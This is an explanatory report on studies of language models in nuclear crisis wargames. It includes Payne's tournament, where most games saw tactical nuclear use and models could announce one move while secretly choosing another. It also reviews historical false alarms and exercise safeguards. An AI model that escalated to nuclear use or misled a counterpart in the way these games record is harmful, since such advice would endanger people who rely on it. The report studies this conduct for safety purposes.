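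That experiment had no human players for comparison. Max Lamparth, Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues, some of them at Stanford's Hoover Institution, compared language models with people in a wargame about a fictional crisis between the United States and China. They had 107 national security experts play in teams, then had the models simulate the teams' responses. The models were more aggressive than the experts, and their answers depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario. They also failed to reflect how much real opponents differ from one another. The game had no nuclear options, so it cannot show whether experts would be slower than models to use nuclear weapons.

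Schneider has summed up her team's experience with such games by saying, "It's almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation". According to The Decoder, she does not know why this is. Developers have long since replaced the models in these early studies, so the results may not apply to current ones.

In 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a much more elaborate tournament between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, described in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the crisis, predicted the other's move, announced what they would do and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.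 To simulate accidents, the software occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, without telling the opponent that the move was accidental.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. In the other game, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns, and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, such as putting forces on alert. In 16 games, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear strike.

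All-out nuclear war, which most people probably imagine from the headlines, was much rarer. Models reached it three times, and Gemini chose it deliberately once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a lower step on the ladder, and the accident rule raised it to all-out war.

The available actions included eight concessions, but no model ever chose one, even when it was losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only about a quarter of the time.

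Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's behaviour greatly. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, usually because it held back while they escalated. In games with a deadline, it won six out of eight and became far more willing to threaten or use nuclear weapons. Payne suspects that its training discourages escalation but that the prospect of certain defeat can overcome this. He cannot confirm this explanation without access to OpenAI's training methods. He also acknowledges that the games with deadlines used different scenarios, so other differences between the scenarios may explain part of the change.

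### Did the models or the game cause the escalation?

Payne's games gave the models reasons to escalate. Every game had a winner and a loser, and some scenarios included a statement that a player's opportunity might not come again. Claude quoted that statement in explaining why it had to press its advantage. A human player with the same briefing might also have pressed the advantage.

Two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory ran a small test of AI models in a simulated crisis, which they describe in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026). The crisis was between two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute. The models avoided war when they set their own goals, although they carried out nuclear demonstrations. They also avoided war when the analysts gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the analysts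 told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their models could also write any move, while Payne's had to pick from a list, so League and Dawson cannot tell which difference mattered. They estimate that a few hundred runs of a single model would settle whether the goals or the list of moves has more effect. Those runs would cost little, and somebody should do them before a government bases policy on the 95 percent figure.

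In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment and Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, offer a different explanation. They argue that models learn from a literature full of threats and resolve, because strategists have written far less about how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, while their private doubts stay out of the training data. This is plausible, but it does not explain the restraint of League and Dawson's models, which presumably learned from much the same literature.

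Panda and Reddie also make the more basic objection that a wargame is a way to study human judgment, so games between models provide information about models but very little about a crisis run by people. League and Dawson reply that future leaders will probably decide with AI assistance, which makes the AI's behaviour worth studying in its own right. Both points seem right. Payne's results cannot show how a president would behave, but they are a good reason to test any language model that might advise one.

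The most systematic test of that kind appeared in August 2026. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, had experts write 151 scenarios, of which 76 dealt with escalation and the rest with arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers put the scenarios to eight models, varied which country each model was advising, and asked every question five times with the answers in a different order. This produced about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, a model had to recommend one of five actions:

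- no escalation;
- a threat of conventional force;
- the use of conventional force;
- a nuclear threat;
- the use of nuclear weapons.

No model recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 2 percent of its answers about escalation. The share of answers recommending either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models.

Much of the gap between Jensen and colleagues' figure of below 2 percent and Payne's 95 percent arises because Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, while Payne counted whole games. A typical game in Payne's tournament contained about 31 decisions. If each decision had a 2 percent chance of being nuclear use, independently of the others, at least one side would use nuclear weapons in nearly half the games. Reaching 95 percent of games would take a rate of about 9 percent per decision. The rest of the gap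 could come from the models, the victory conditions or the pressure that builds up over a long game.

The benchmark's most worrying finding is that models often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. On 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A commander who asked such a model once could not tell that the next answer might be different. However, a consistent model is not necessarily safe. Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

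Adding sentences that said the state's survival was at risk and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike also made three of the eight models more likely to recommend a nuclear option. The largest increase was about 8 percentage points, for DeepSeek. Which country the models advised had a bigger effect. On average, they recommended nuclear threats or use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States.

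Jensen and colleagues avoid calling this bias, because the right advice may differ between countries with different nuclear doctrines. They had no human experts answer the same questions, so they cannot say whether people would be more cautious or more consistent. The fixed list of answers also restricted the models. In a follow-up test that allowed "none of the above", models rejected the list in 12 of 64 answers about escalation. Across all topics, most of the alternatives they gave listed options or attached conditions to them.

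### An AI adversary for human officers

In November 2025, George Mason University's National Security Institute ran an exercise in which fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from twelve NATO countries faced ChatGPT 4.0, which played Russia (Wolfe, 2026, *Playing the Adversary*). The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform with a naval escort anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. The institute prompted the model to weigh Russia's goals, the influence of its ministries and security services, and the risk of escalation.

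The model was a competent opponent. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard ships, protested at the United Nations, banned exports of Arctic oil, staged video of the boarding and planned undersea operations that Russia could deny. The attachés split between those who wanted to keep up the pressure and those who feared losing the argument in public. Some also said the speed of the model's replies kept them under constant pressure.

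Four specialists on Russia then reviewed the model's moves and found them too logical. The model never made a nuclear threat and never overreacted, while the specialists expected Russian leaders to be more volatile and more sensitive to humiliation. The model also made factual mistakes. It offered Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not sell to Poland. It also justified a "safety zone" with a treaty that does not provide for one, as the Latvian attaché pointed out during the game.

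The absence of nuclear threats contrasts sharply with Payne's tournament. Wolfe attributes the model's caution partly to the prompt, which penalised escalation. This fits League and Dawson's suspicion that a game's rules shape what models do. The comparison with Payne's tournament is only suggestive, because the two studies also used different models, opponents and crises.

It is hard to judge how well ChatGPT imitated Russia, because the institute ran only one game and had no human team playing Russia for comparison. The specialists could judge only whether the moves looked plausible, so they would have rated a model highly for matching their expectations even if the real Russia would act differently. A model may also repeat history when a different move would make more sense. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier.

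### What should change in an exercise

Organisers should pay close attention to the list of options, because the evidence about it comes from people and changing it would cost almost nothing. In *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente propose listing "do not launch" and "pause and verify" on the same page and in the same format as the strikes. They want to abolish nuclear weapons, but the proposal makes just as much sense for someone who wants to keep them. The real briefing materials should change first, because an exercise that offers a restrained option missing from the president's actual list will make leaders look more careful than they would be in a crisis. Organisers can test the proposal by giving half the teams in an exercise the current list and half the revised one.

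Horowitz and Kahn's method of asking for an answer before and after the advice would also work well in the two-hour exercise with the faulty missile classifier. Warning officers could write down the chance of an attack after looking at the raw satellite data, and again after seeing the classifier's label. The difference would measure the classifier's influence on each officer. Making a first estimate might itself reduce automation bias, so some teams should skip it. If the teams that make the estimate reject more false alarms, the armed forces could make it routine.

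Some effects are too small for an exercise to detect. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, describing the AI adviser as fully tested raised the rate of switching by less than 2 percentage points. Reliably detecting a difference that small would take nearly 10,000 independent answers in each group, which only a survey could collect.

If an exercise uses a language model as an adviser and aims to compare teams, the organisers should collect several of the model's answers beforehand and choose which ones each team receives. If teams queried the model live, one might be advised to threaten a nuclear strike and another to wait, simply because the model's answers vary. In a separate session, players could see all the answers side by side, to test whether seeing the model's advice conflict makes them more cautious.

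A model can usefully play the rival if a person checks its facts before the players see its moves. The organisers should write down the model's goals and run the scenario with at least two different sets of goals, since changing them may be enough to make a cautious opponent reckless. Panda and Reddie would rather use models to draft injects, prepare answers to players' questions and look for patterns in the transcripts. These uses are safer because people still make all the decisions the exercise is meant to study.

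Organisers should not use Payne's 95 percent figure to set how often an exercise ends in nuclear war, or the benchmark's figures for each country to set how aggressively its leader behaves, because both depend on the particular models and questions used. They also should not cite the CSIS games as a reason to leave AI out, since those games never compared a crisis with AI to one without it.

The deadline is worth varying, even though the most dramatic evidence about deadlines comes from a model. AI is supposed to give leaders more time, so organisers could give half the teams ten extra minutes and see whether they use them to check the warning or just take longer to make the same decision.

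## Exercises that were mistaken for real attacks

A crisis exercise is safe only if everyone who sees it knows it is an exercise. But it must resemble a real crisis for the players to learn much, and that resemblance makes it easier to mistake for one. In 1979, test data reached live American warning screens. In 1983, parts of the Soviet armed forces may have mistaken a NATO exercise for preparations for war. In 2018, a warning officer in Hawaii mistook a drill for a real missile attack and alerted the whole state.

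### Test data on live screens, November 1979

In the early hours of 9 November 1979, screens at the warning centre in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The same picture appeared at Strategic Air Command in Nebraska and at the Pentagon's command centre, so it did not look like a fault in one display. Wright (2015) writes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the pattern was unmistakably that of an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles.

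*The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a National Security Archive collection of declassified records, describes how NORAD, the American and Canadian command that ran the warning centre, responded by alerting its interceptor force. Ten fighters took off. The president's airborne command post also took off, without the president or the secretary of defense on board.

The best-known account of events in Washington comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former director of the CIA. A military aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, and told him that the Soviet Union had launched some 250 missiles. Brzezinski thought Carter would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation and asked the aide to call back with confirmation. On the second call, the aide reported 2,200 missiles. A minute before Brzezinski planned to call Carter, the aide called again to say that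 other warning systems had reported no launches.

NORAD's officers gave a less dramatic account, telling a visiting senator that they had thought almost from the start that the warning was very probably false. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, the test data ran for three minutes, and NORAD was confident after eight minutes that there was no attack. Gates was retelling Brzezinski's story years later, so some details may be wrong. But both accounts could be true if officials in Washington heard the reported number of missiles but not NORAD's doubts about it.

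Engineers were using NORAD's computers to test software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow passed to the regular warning display. Press reports, based on Pentagon briefings, wrongly said that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, which would have been easier to fix. NORAD could never reproduce the failure, and four months later its commander still didn't know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

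NORAD had seen the danger of testing on these computers and asked for a separate test computer, but the request failed for lack of funds. By June 1980 the Pentagon listed one among its corrective measures. A faulty chip caused that month's false alarms, so a test computer would not have prevented them. This time NORAD kept its fighters on the ground.

### Able Archer, November 1983

Able Archer was an annual exercise in which NATO headquarters practised releasing nuclear weapons. In the 1983 scenario, Soviet forces invaded Western Europe with chemical weapons, and NATO eventually replied with nuclear strikes. Soviet intelligence watched the exercise every year, but in 1983 NATO used new procedures and message formats. The imaginary forces also moved up through several stages of alert instead of starting at general alert as in earlier years, and some American crews practised taxiing aircraft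 out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads.

*The Soviet "War Scare"* (President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, 1990), mostly declassified in 2015, examines the Soviet response to NATO's 1983 Able Archer exercise. The board reviewed hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 officials. According to the board, Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them, and some aircraft were kept at 30 minutes' readiness around the clock. Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions, significantly more than during earlier Able Archer exercises.

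Leonard Perroots, the US Air Force's intelligence chief in Europe, saw signs of this alert but advised against raising the American one. The board thought the officers involved had acted correctly, but "out of instinct, not informed guidance", because nobody had told them that Moscow might really fear an attack.

The board had little doubt that the Soviets were worried, though it could not tell how deeply. It acknowledged that American intelligence had detected no large-scale mobilisation. It was most critical of two 1984 intelligence estimates that had confidently dismissed the Soviet fears as propaganda. For questions this important, it wanted analysts to weigh both how likely each explanation was and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. By that reasoning, even a modest chance that the fear was real would have justified running exercises differently. The board recommended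 a review of how the United States managed them.

Several historians who have used archives in the former Soviet bloc doubt that war was close. Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), shows that East German officers knew the exercise's script in advance and wrote that its nuclear stage did not reflect NATO's real view of the situation. Soviet officers monitored a signal on NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognise a genuine release order. The Politburo, the Soviet ruling committee, discussed only domestic business when it met on 15 November. Miles also dates the end of the Soviet alert to 9 November, while the board put it at 11 November. The exercise was just turning to nuclear use on 9 November, and a frightened government would have stayed on alert.

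Much of the story of panic in Moscow comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain. He described an urgent telegram about preparations for a nuclear strike, but no copy has turned up in the archives.

Miles makes a strong case that Soviet leaders never considered striking first. His evidence about the armed forces is weaker, because many Soviet files remain closed and some of his witnesses were retired officials speaking decades later. In a confidential analysis from February 1984, part of which the National Security Archive has published, the Soviet General Staff complained that NATO's 1983 exercises had been hard to distinguish from preparations for a large attack. Two senior CIA officials who answered Perroots's later warnings also accepted that Soviet air units had gone on abnormally high alert in response to the exercise.

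The most likely reading is that nobody in Moscow came close to ordering a strike, but that some Soviet air units readied nuclear weapons at least partly because of an exercise. The greater danger was that American commanders might have responded with an alert of their own, and Soviet officers would then have seen real preparations.

### A computer score for the danger of attack

The board thought a KGB computer model had added to Soviet fears. The model, VRYAN (from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack"), went into service in 1979, by the board's account. It held 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data, based on factors that Soviet analysts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 people kept it up to date, and the Politburo reportedly received its results every month.

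VRYAN scored Soviet power on a scale where American power was 100. It did not detect missiles or calculate the probability of an attack. The KGB assumed that the United States might strike first if it gained a decisive lead, so it treated a score of 70 as comfortable, 60 as safe and 40 as critical. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. An error of 11 percent would have lowered it to 40, and nobody could test the weights used to calculate it because there had been no nuclear war to compare them with.

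The board repeats a claim from a redacted source that the Soviet Union would have attacked within weeks of the score falling below 40. But it found no evidence that the Politburo had made any plans based on the model. It suspected that Soviet leaders trusted the score because almost all of them had trained as engineers.

Miles describes a much less advanced project. A month before Able Archer, the head of KGB foreign intelligence told his East German counterpart that the central decisions about it had not yet been made. The Soviet bloc's intelligence services did not settle the final list of 292 warning signs until 1986. The two accounts may differ partly because one concerns a model of the balance of power that was already running, while the other concerns an unfinished system for processing signs of an attack.

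An exercise was more likely to show up in the warning signs that KGB officers abroad had to look for than in a score based on budgets and labour, which it would hardly have changed. These signs included full car parks at government buildings, blood drives and inspections of fallout shelters. Some officers in London did not believe that an attack was coming, but the KGB's London station sent alarming reports because Moscow demanded them. A better computer would have processed those reports faster, but it would not have made them more accurate.

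### Thirty-eight minutes in Hawaii

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting and telephone networks, investigated the Hawaii alert. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) gives the FCC's preliminary findings. At the shift change on the morning of 13 January, the night supervisor at the state's emergency agency decided to surprise the day shift with a missile drill. The day supervisor thought the drill was for the night shift and so was not there to supervise when it began.

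- **8:05:** The night supervisor phones the day shift, pretending to be the US military's Pacific Command, and plays a recording. It begins and ends with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but it also includes the words "this is not a drill", from the script for a real alert.
- **8:07:** One officer, who later reports hearing only the second phrase, sends a real missile alert to phones, radios and televisions across the state.
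- **8:08:** The officer's own phone sounds the alarm, and the staff realise what has happened.
- **8:12:** The agency cancels the alert. This stops further transmission but tells nobody that the warning was false.
- **8:20:** The agency posts a correction on social media. The governor shares it four minutes later, having been delayed because he did not know his Twitter password.
- **8:31:** After consulting federal officials, the agency starts to write a correction for phones and broadcasters.
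- **8:45:** The correction goes out, 38 minutes after the alert.

An intercontinental missile would have landed sooner. The agency had practised sending the warning for months but had never planned how to withdraw one.

The FCC blamed human error and poor safeguards. One person could alert the whole state without asking anyone else. The software listed test and live alerts in the same menu, under the same log-in, and showed the same prompt before sending either: "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" An officer who believed the missile was real would naturally have clicked yes. The state agency also ran an unusual number of surprise drills.

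The officer refused to speak to the investigators, so Wiley could not say whether the officer's account was credible. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*, the final report accepted that the officer had believed the threat was real. The other officers on duty had understood the recording, but one officer's misunderstanding was enough to cause the false alert.

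Hawaii's emergency management agency now requires two officers to approve every alert and test, keeps a correction ready in case of a false alert, and warns supervisors before drills. KCUR's *FCC On Hawaii's Bogus Alert* (2018) reported that the FCC also advised emergency workers to stop saying "this is not a drill" during drills.

Pacific Command knew throughout that there was no missile, so the mistake never came close to involving the nuclear forces. But Fowlkes (2018), in *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings*, told Congress that it had damaged the credibility of future warnings.

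### What AI adds

No public record shows AI causing a mistake of this kind in a nuclear exercise, but it could make all three kinds more likely.

The first risk is that material made for an exercise leaks. The two-hour exercise, for example, trains players to resist forgeries, so its fake video of the rival's leader has to be convincing. If a player films the screen and sends the clip to a friend, it can spread with nothing to show that it came from an exercise.

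Exercise data can also get into the AI models that a state relies on. The simulated attack of 1979 ran for three minutes, but one in a classifier's training data could affect its output until engineers found the data and retrained the model. If the simulated attack is labelled "harmless", the classifier may learn to dismiss a real attack, because a good simulation looks like the real thing. A language model that searches old reports could also mislead its users by summarising an exercise report without the heading that identifies it as an exercise.

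A rival's AI may also mistake the exercise for an attack. Software that looks for departures from a normal pattern would probably flag the very features that were new in Able Archer, such as the changed message formats. But a model trained on years of exercises might recognise an annual one more reliably than a nervous officer would. The state running the exercise cannot inspect its rival's software, so it won't know which outcome to expect.

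### Safeguards and what they cost

The surest way to prevent a repeat of the 1979 false alarm is to keep exercises off any network that carries real warnings or orders. Test and live systems should have different log-ins and look different on the screen. AI tools used in the exercise should have no connection to the internet or to live databases, and organisers should delete the tools' stored data afterwards. However, players then don't practise on the equipment they would use in a crisis, so they may not discover that a real link is broken. Organisers can partly address this by running realistic scenarios on the isolated network and sending obviously artificial messages over the real one.

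Labels on exercise material have to survive copying. Many messaging services strip out the hidden data that identifies a file, so the word "exercise" should appear across every frame of a video, and a voice should repeat it throughout any audio. True and false items in the exercise must carry the same label, or players will use it to spot the fakes. The labels make the exercise somewhat less tense, because they keep reminding players that it isn't real. Inventing the rival country and its leader would make a leaked clip less dangerous, but players could then no longer use what they know about the real country and leader.

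Data records from exercises need a machine-readable mark so that live systems and training programs reject them automatically. But an enemy who could attach the mark to real sensor data might hide an attack, so the live system should show an officer what it has rejected.

Every exercise also needs a stop word that anyone, whatever their rank, may use if they become confused or a real emergency begins. The word must never appear in the script. In Hawaii, the drill included the phrase that should have identified a real attack. A player under pressure may use the stop word too readily and spoil an expensive session, but this is a minor drawback because the organisers can resume or repeat it.

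Giving rivals advance notice of an exercise addresses the danger of 1983, that they will mistake it for a real attack. According to the National Security Archive, some American officials were already suggesting in early 1984 that Washington warn Moscow of nuclear exercises. In 1989 the two governments agreed to give each other 14 days' notice of one large exercise with heavy bombers each year. The European Leadership Network now proposes that states also give notice of exercises involving autonomous systems. But notice also lets a rival prepare to collect intelligence, and it can spoil a surprise test if the crews learn of it.

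Advance notice alone might not have prevented the 1983 alert, because the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, already knew that Able Archer was coming. Soviet planners expected NATO to use a large exercise as cover for an attack, as the Soviet Union had used exercises to move troops into Czechoslovakia in 1968. What a rival sees during an exercise therefore matters too. The White House kept President Reagan and the Joint Chiefs of Staff out of Able Archer to show that it was only a rehearsal, but leaders who stay away do not get to practise. A sensible compromise is for them to rehearse privately, when no bombers or missile units are moving.

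The last safeguard is an open line to the rival, with someone on duty who knows the exercise plan and has the authority to stop the exercise. After the alarm of 1979, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the incident was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The United States took 20 days to reply and called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable". In a crisis, an answer has to come within minutes. The real hotline must stay free during an exercise, so players who want to call the rival's leader have to speak to an actor on another line. They learn what they would say, but not whether the hotline works or how long a translated answer takes. Both governments can test that separately.

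## What reviews and drills have achieved in submarines, reactors, aviation and surgery

No government can count the nuclear wars that reviews or exercises have prevented. Submarines, reactors, airliners and operating theatres have had enough accidents to provide data, so they offer a better test of whether inspecting a dangerous system and rehearsing its failures makes it safer. The data can overstate the benefit, though, because equipment improved over the same decades. A programme that starts just after a disaster will also usually look successful, because the next few years are likely to have fewer accidents with or without it.

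### Submarines after *Thresher*

On 10 April 1963 the USS *Thresher*, the first of a new class of American nuclear submarines, sank during a deep test dive with 129 people aboard. Nobody knows the exact cause, but Sullivan (2003) gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*. A pipe joint probably burst in the engine room, and the crew could not reach the equipment needed to stop the flooding. Salt water short-circuited electrical components, which shut down the reactor and left the submarine without propulsion. As a last resort, the crew tried to blow the water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture in the air probably froze and blocked the pipes.

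The Navy had already had a warning about *Thresher*'s silver-brazed joints, roughly 3,000 of which were exposed to the pressure of the sea. During her last stay in the shipyard, inspectors tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, on condition that the tests did not delay the ship. Fourteen percent were substandard, which suggests that more than 400 of the 3,000 were. According to Invention & Technology's *What Sank The Thresher?*, investigators found that builders had held the nuclear plant of every such submarine to much stricter standards than the rest of the vessel.

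The Navy immediately limited how deep its submarines could dive, and in June it created SUBSAFE, a safety programme that it still runs. SUBSAFE covers only keeping water out of a submarine and getting the submarine back to the surface if water comes in. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. The Navy certifies each new submarine before its sea trials, reviews it again before unrestricted operations, and repeats the process after every major overhaul.

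Certification depends on signed records of every relevant design, part, weld and test. If a record is missing, the Navy has no basis for certifying the submarine, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". Anyone who later opens a certified system must document the work and show that the system is back in its certified condition. Auditors examine both individual submarines and the organisations that do the work, including private shipyards and the Navy's own headquarters.

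Three offices have to agree before a submarine goes to sea. The programme manager, who is responsible for cost and schedule, presents the case for certification. An engineer from the technical authority, which sets the standards, and someone from the safety office, which runs the audits, must both attend. Any of the three can stop the process until the others have resolved the problem.

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or one every three years. In the next 40 years it lost one, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which it had not certified under its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE. Orzalli, a retired admiral who once chaired the programme's oversight committee, writes that the Navy lost no certified submarine in SUBSAFE's first 50 years.

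The comparison overstates the programme's benefit, because most of the 16 losses happened before the end of the Second World War, in much cruder submarines. The Navy lost only three between the war and the start of SUBSAFE. One of those had a battery fire and another collided with a ship, so only *Thresher* was clearly the kind of loss SUBSAFE is meant to prevent. At a rate of one such loss in 18 years, the Navy would have expected about three in the next 50, and the chance of having none by luck was roughly 6 percent. This is fairly good evidence that SUBSAFE worked, although a rate based on a single accident could be far off. The survival of the USS *San Francisco* in 2005 also counts in SUBSAFE's favour. The submarine hit an undersea mountain at high speed, which killed one sailor, but the crew managed to surface and sail home.

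Twenty years of success weakened the programme. In 1984 the Navy ordered an evaluation of all of SUBSAFE, and a year later it made the safety office independent. The office's audits and a panel of senior engineers found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success". People had begun to treat the standards as goals rather than requirements. The Navy now requires submarine workers to take annual training that includes listening to a two-minute recording of a hull collapsing. Sullivan still worried in 2003 that staff cuts would leave too few engineers to oversee the work.

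### Reactors after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the valve had closed, misjudged how much water was in the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made a similar mistake with a stuck valve 18 months earlier, but nobody had passed the lesson on to the crew in Pennsylvania.

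By the end of 1979, the US nuclear industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to review its own plants. Roughly every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies spends about two weeks at a plant, watches the crews work and grades the plant. The results go privately to the company's chief executive. INPO cannot close a reactor, but executives learn how their plants compare with others, and insurers charge more for plants with poor grades. The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), can close a reactor. In 1987 it shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding operators asleep on duty, and pressure from INPO then helped force out the company's top managers.

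Operators also began to practise much more. Many had previously trained on a simulator of another plant's control room, or on no simulator at all. The NRC later required a simulator that matched the operators' own plant. American crews now typically spend about one week in six in training and take a simulator test every year. An operator who fails has to retrain and pass before returning to the controls.

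American reactors averaged about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns each in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. Better-run plants would have fewer shutdowns, but it is impossible to say how much of the decline INPO or the simulators caused. Every American nuclear operator joined INPO, so there is no comparison group, and the NRC ordered many equipment changes in the same years. Shutdowns also measure the risk of a meltdown only indirectly. No American power reactor has melted down since 1979, but meltdowns are so rare that, with moderate luck, the industry could have had the same record without peer review.

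After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, nuclear operators formed an association that extended peer review to the rest of the world. The company that ran Fukushima Daiichi in Japan was a member, but the association's reviews dealt mainly with how people ran a plant and paid little attention to its design. The reviews did not lead the company to build a higher sea wall. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the plant and knocked out its power, and three reactors melted down.

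### The European stress tests

The European Union responded with "stress tests" of about 145 reactors. Operators assessed their own plants, national regulators checked the assessments, and teams from other countries reviewed the regulators' reports. Operators had to assume that a plant had lost its power and cooling, whatever the cause and however unlikely, and work out how long the staff would have before the fuel overheated.

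In October 2012 the European Commission reported that nearly every plant needed improvements, at a total cost of 10 to 25 billion euros:

- Operators had not used current standards to estimate the earthquake risk at 54 reactors and the flood risk at 62.
- At 81 reactors, the equipment for fighting a severe accident was stored where the same disaster could destroy it.
- At four reactors, the staff would have had less than an hour to restore power or cooling.

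No national regulator closed a reactor because of the tests. Governments published plans for the improvements, and in 2015 Europe's regulators jointly found that progress varied and needed to speed up. France, for example, had planned to install an extra, heavily protected diesel generator at each reactor by the end of 2018, but its regulator had to extend the deadline by two years. France also formed a force of about 300 people who can bring pumps and generators to any plant within a day.

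These results show that the tests found faults and that operators fixed many of them, some very late, but not how many accidents the repairs prevented. The closest thing to a real trial has been at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant, which also took part in the tests. The plant has repeatedly lost all outside power since Russian forces seized it in 2022, and its emergency diesel generators have kept the fuel cool each time. Most of those generators were there before the tests, so little of this success is due to the tests.

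### Emergency exercises and AI at nuclear plants

American nuclear plants must hold a full emergency exercise with the local authorities at least every two years. Participants do not see the scenario in advance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) evaluates the plant's staff, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency evaluates the state and local teams. If the evaluators find a failure serious enough to put the public at risk and nobody corrects it within about four months, the NRC can shut down the reactor.

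The NRC also scores crews in a way that a nuclear command exercise could copy. It counts how often crews correctly classify the emergency, notify the authorities and recommend protective measures in time. If they succeed less than 90 percent of the time over two years, the plant faces extra inspections. The regulator can therefore track crews' performance over time, though only in exercises and a few minor real events.

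The nuclear regulators of Britain, the United States and Canada published joint principles for AI in September 2024. They would judge a system by how much harm its failure could cause and how autonomous it is, so a program that searches maintenance records would face far less scrutiny than one that adjusts the reactor. They acknowledged that there was no agreed way to calculate how often an AI component will fail, so they advised designers to assume that it will and to make sure the rest of the plant can withstand the failure. Saltini and Pan borrowed their proposed limit on the risk of accidental launch from reactor regulation, but reactor regulators do not yet know how to show that an AI component meets such a limit.

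### Airlines and the reporting of mistakes

In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington because its crew had misunderstood a controller's clearance. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had narrowly escaped the same mistake on the same approach, but their company had warned only its own pilots. Since 1976 American pilots and controllers have been able to report errors in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them.

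The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) added its own non-punitive programmes in the late 1990s. FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) describes a case similar to false missile warnings. Airliners carry a system that alerts pilots when they fly too close to the ground. Voluntary reports revealed that it sometimes sounded when there was no danger, and that pilots were becoming desensitised to it. An inspector who checked only that the equipment worked would have missed this problem. Analysts worked out which conditions set off the false alerts, and a joint team from government and industry devised two changes that reduced them.

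The joint team, called the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, dates from 1997. It cannot ground aircraft, and airlines adopt its measures voluntarily, though FAA inspectors may watch an airline more closely if it ignores a risk the team has identified. By 2018, the team's members had adopted more than 100 measures.

Its early target was to cut the risk of fatal airline accidents in the United States by 80 percent in ten years. AeroSafety World (December 2007) reported a fall of 73 percent. The FAA reports that "fatality risk" fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008. The two figures cover slightly different periods and may also use different measures, since the risk to passengers depends on how many people die in each crash as well as on the number of crashes.

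Both figures are impressive, but neither measures the team's own contribution. The FAA also credits new aircraft, regulations and other activities. There was no comparison group of airlines outside the effort, and fatal accidents had been becoming rarer for decades before the team existed. The evidence is better for particular kinds of accident. Since US airlines installed the terrain alert, they have had almost no crashes in which pilots flew a sound aircraft into the ground. The team promoted the alert, but the FAA also made it compulsory, so the team deserves only part of the credit for this improvement.

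A collision in 2025 showed that collecting safety data is not enough to prevent accidents. On 29 January an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. FLYING, an aviation magazine, reports that investigators found more than 15,000 near misses between helicopters and airliners there from October 2021 to December 2024. In 85 of them, the aircraft came extremely close. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had this data but did not analyse it sufficiently or act in time. It also failed to act on the recommendations of local controllers who had raised concerns. The board investigates accidents and is independent of the FAA.

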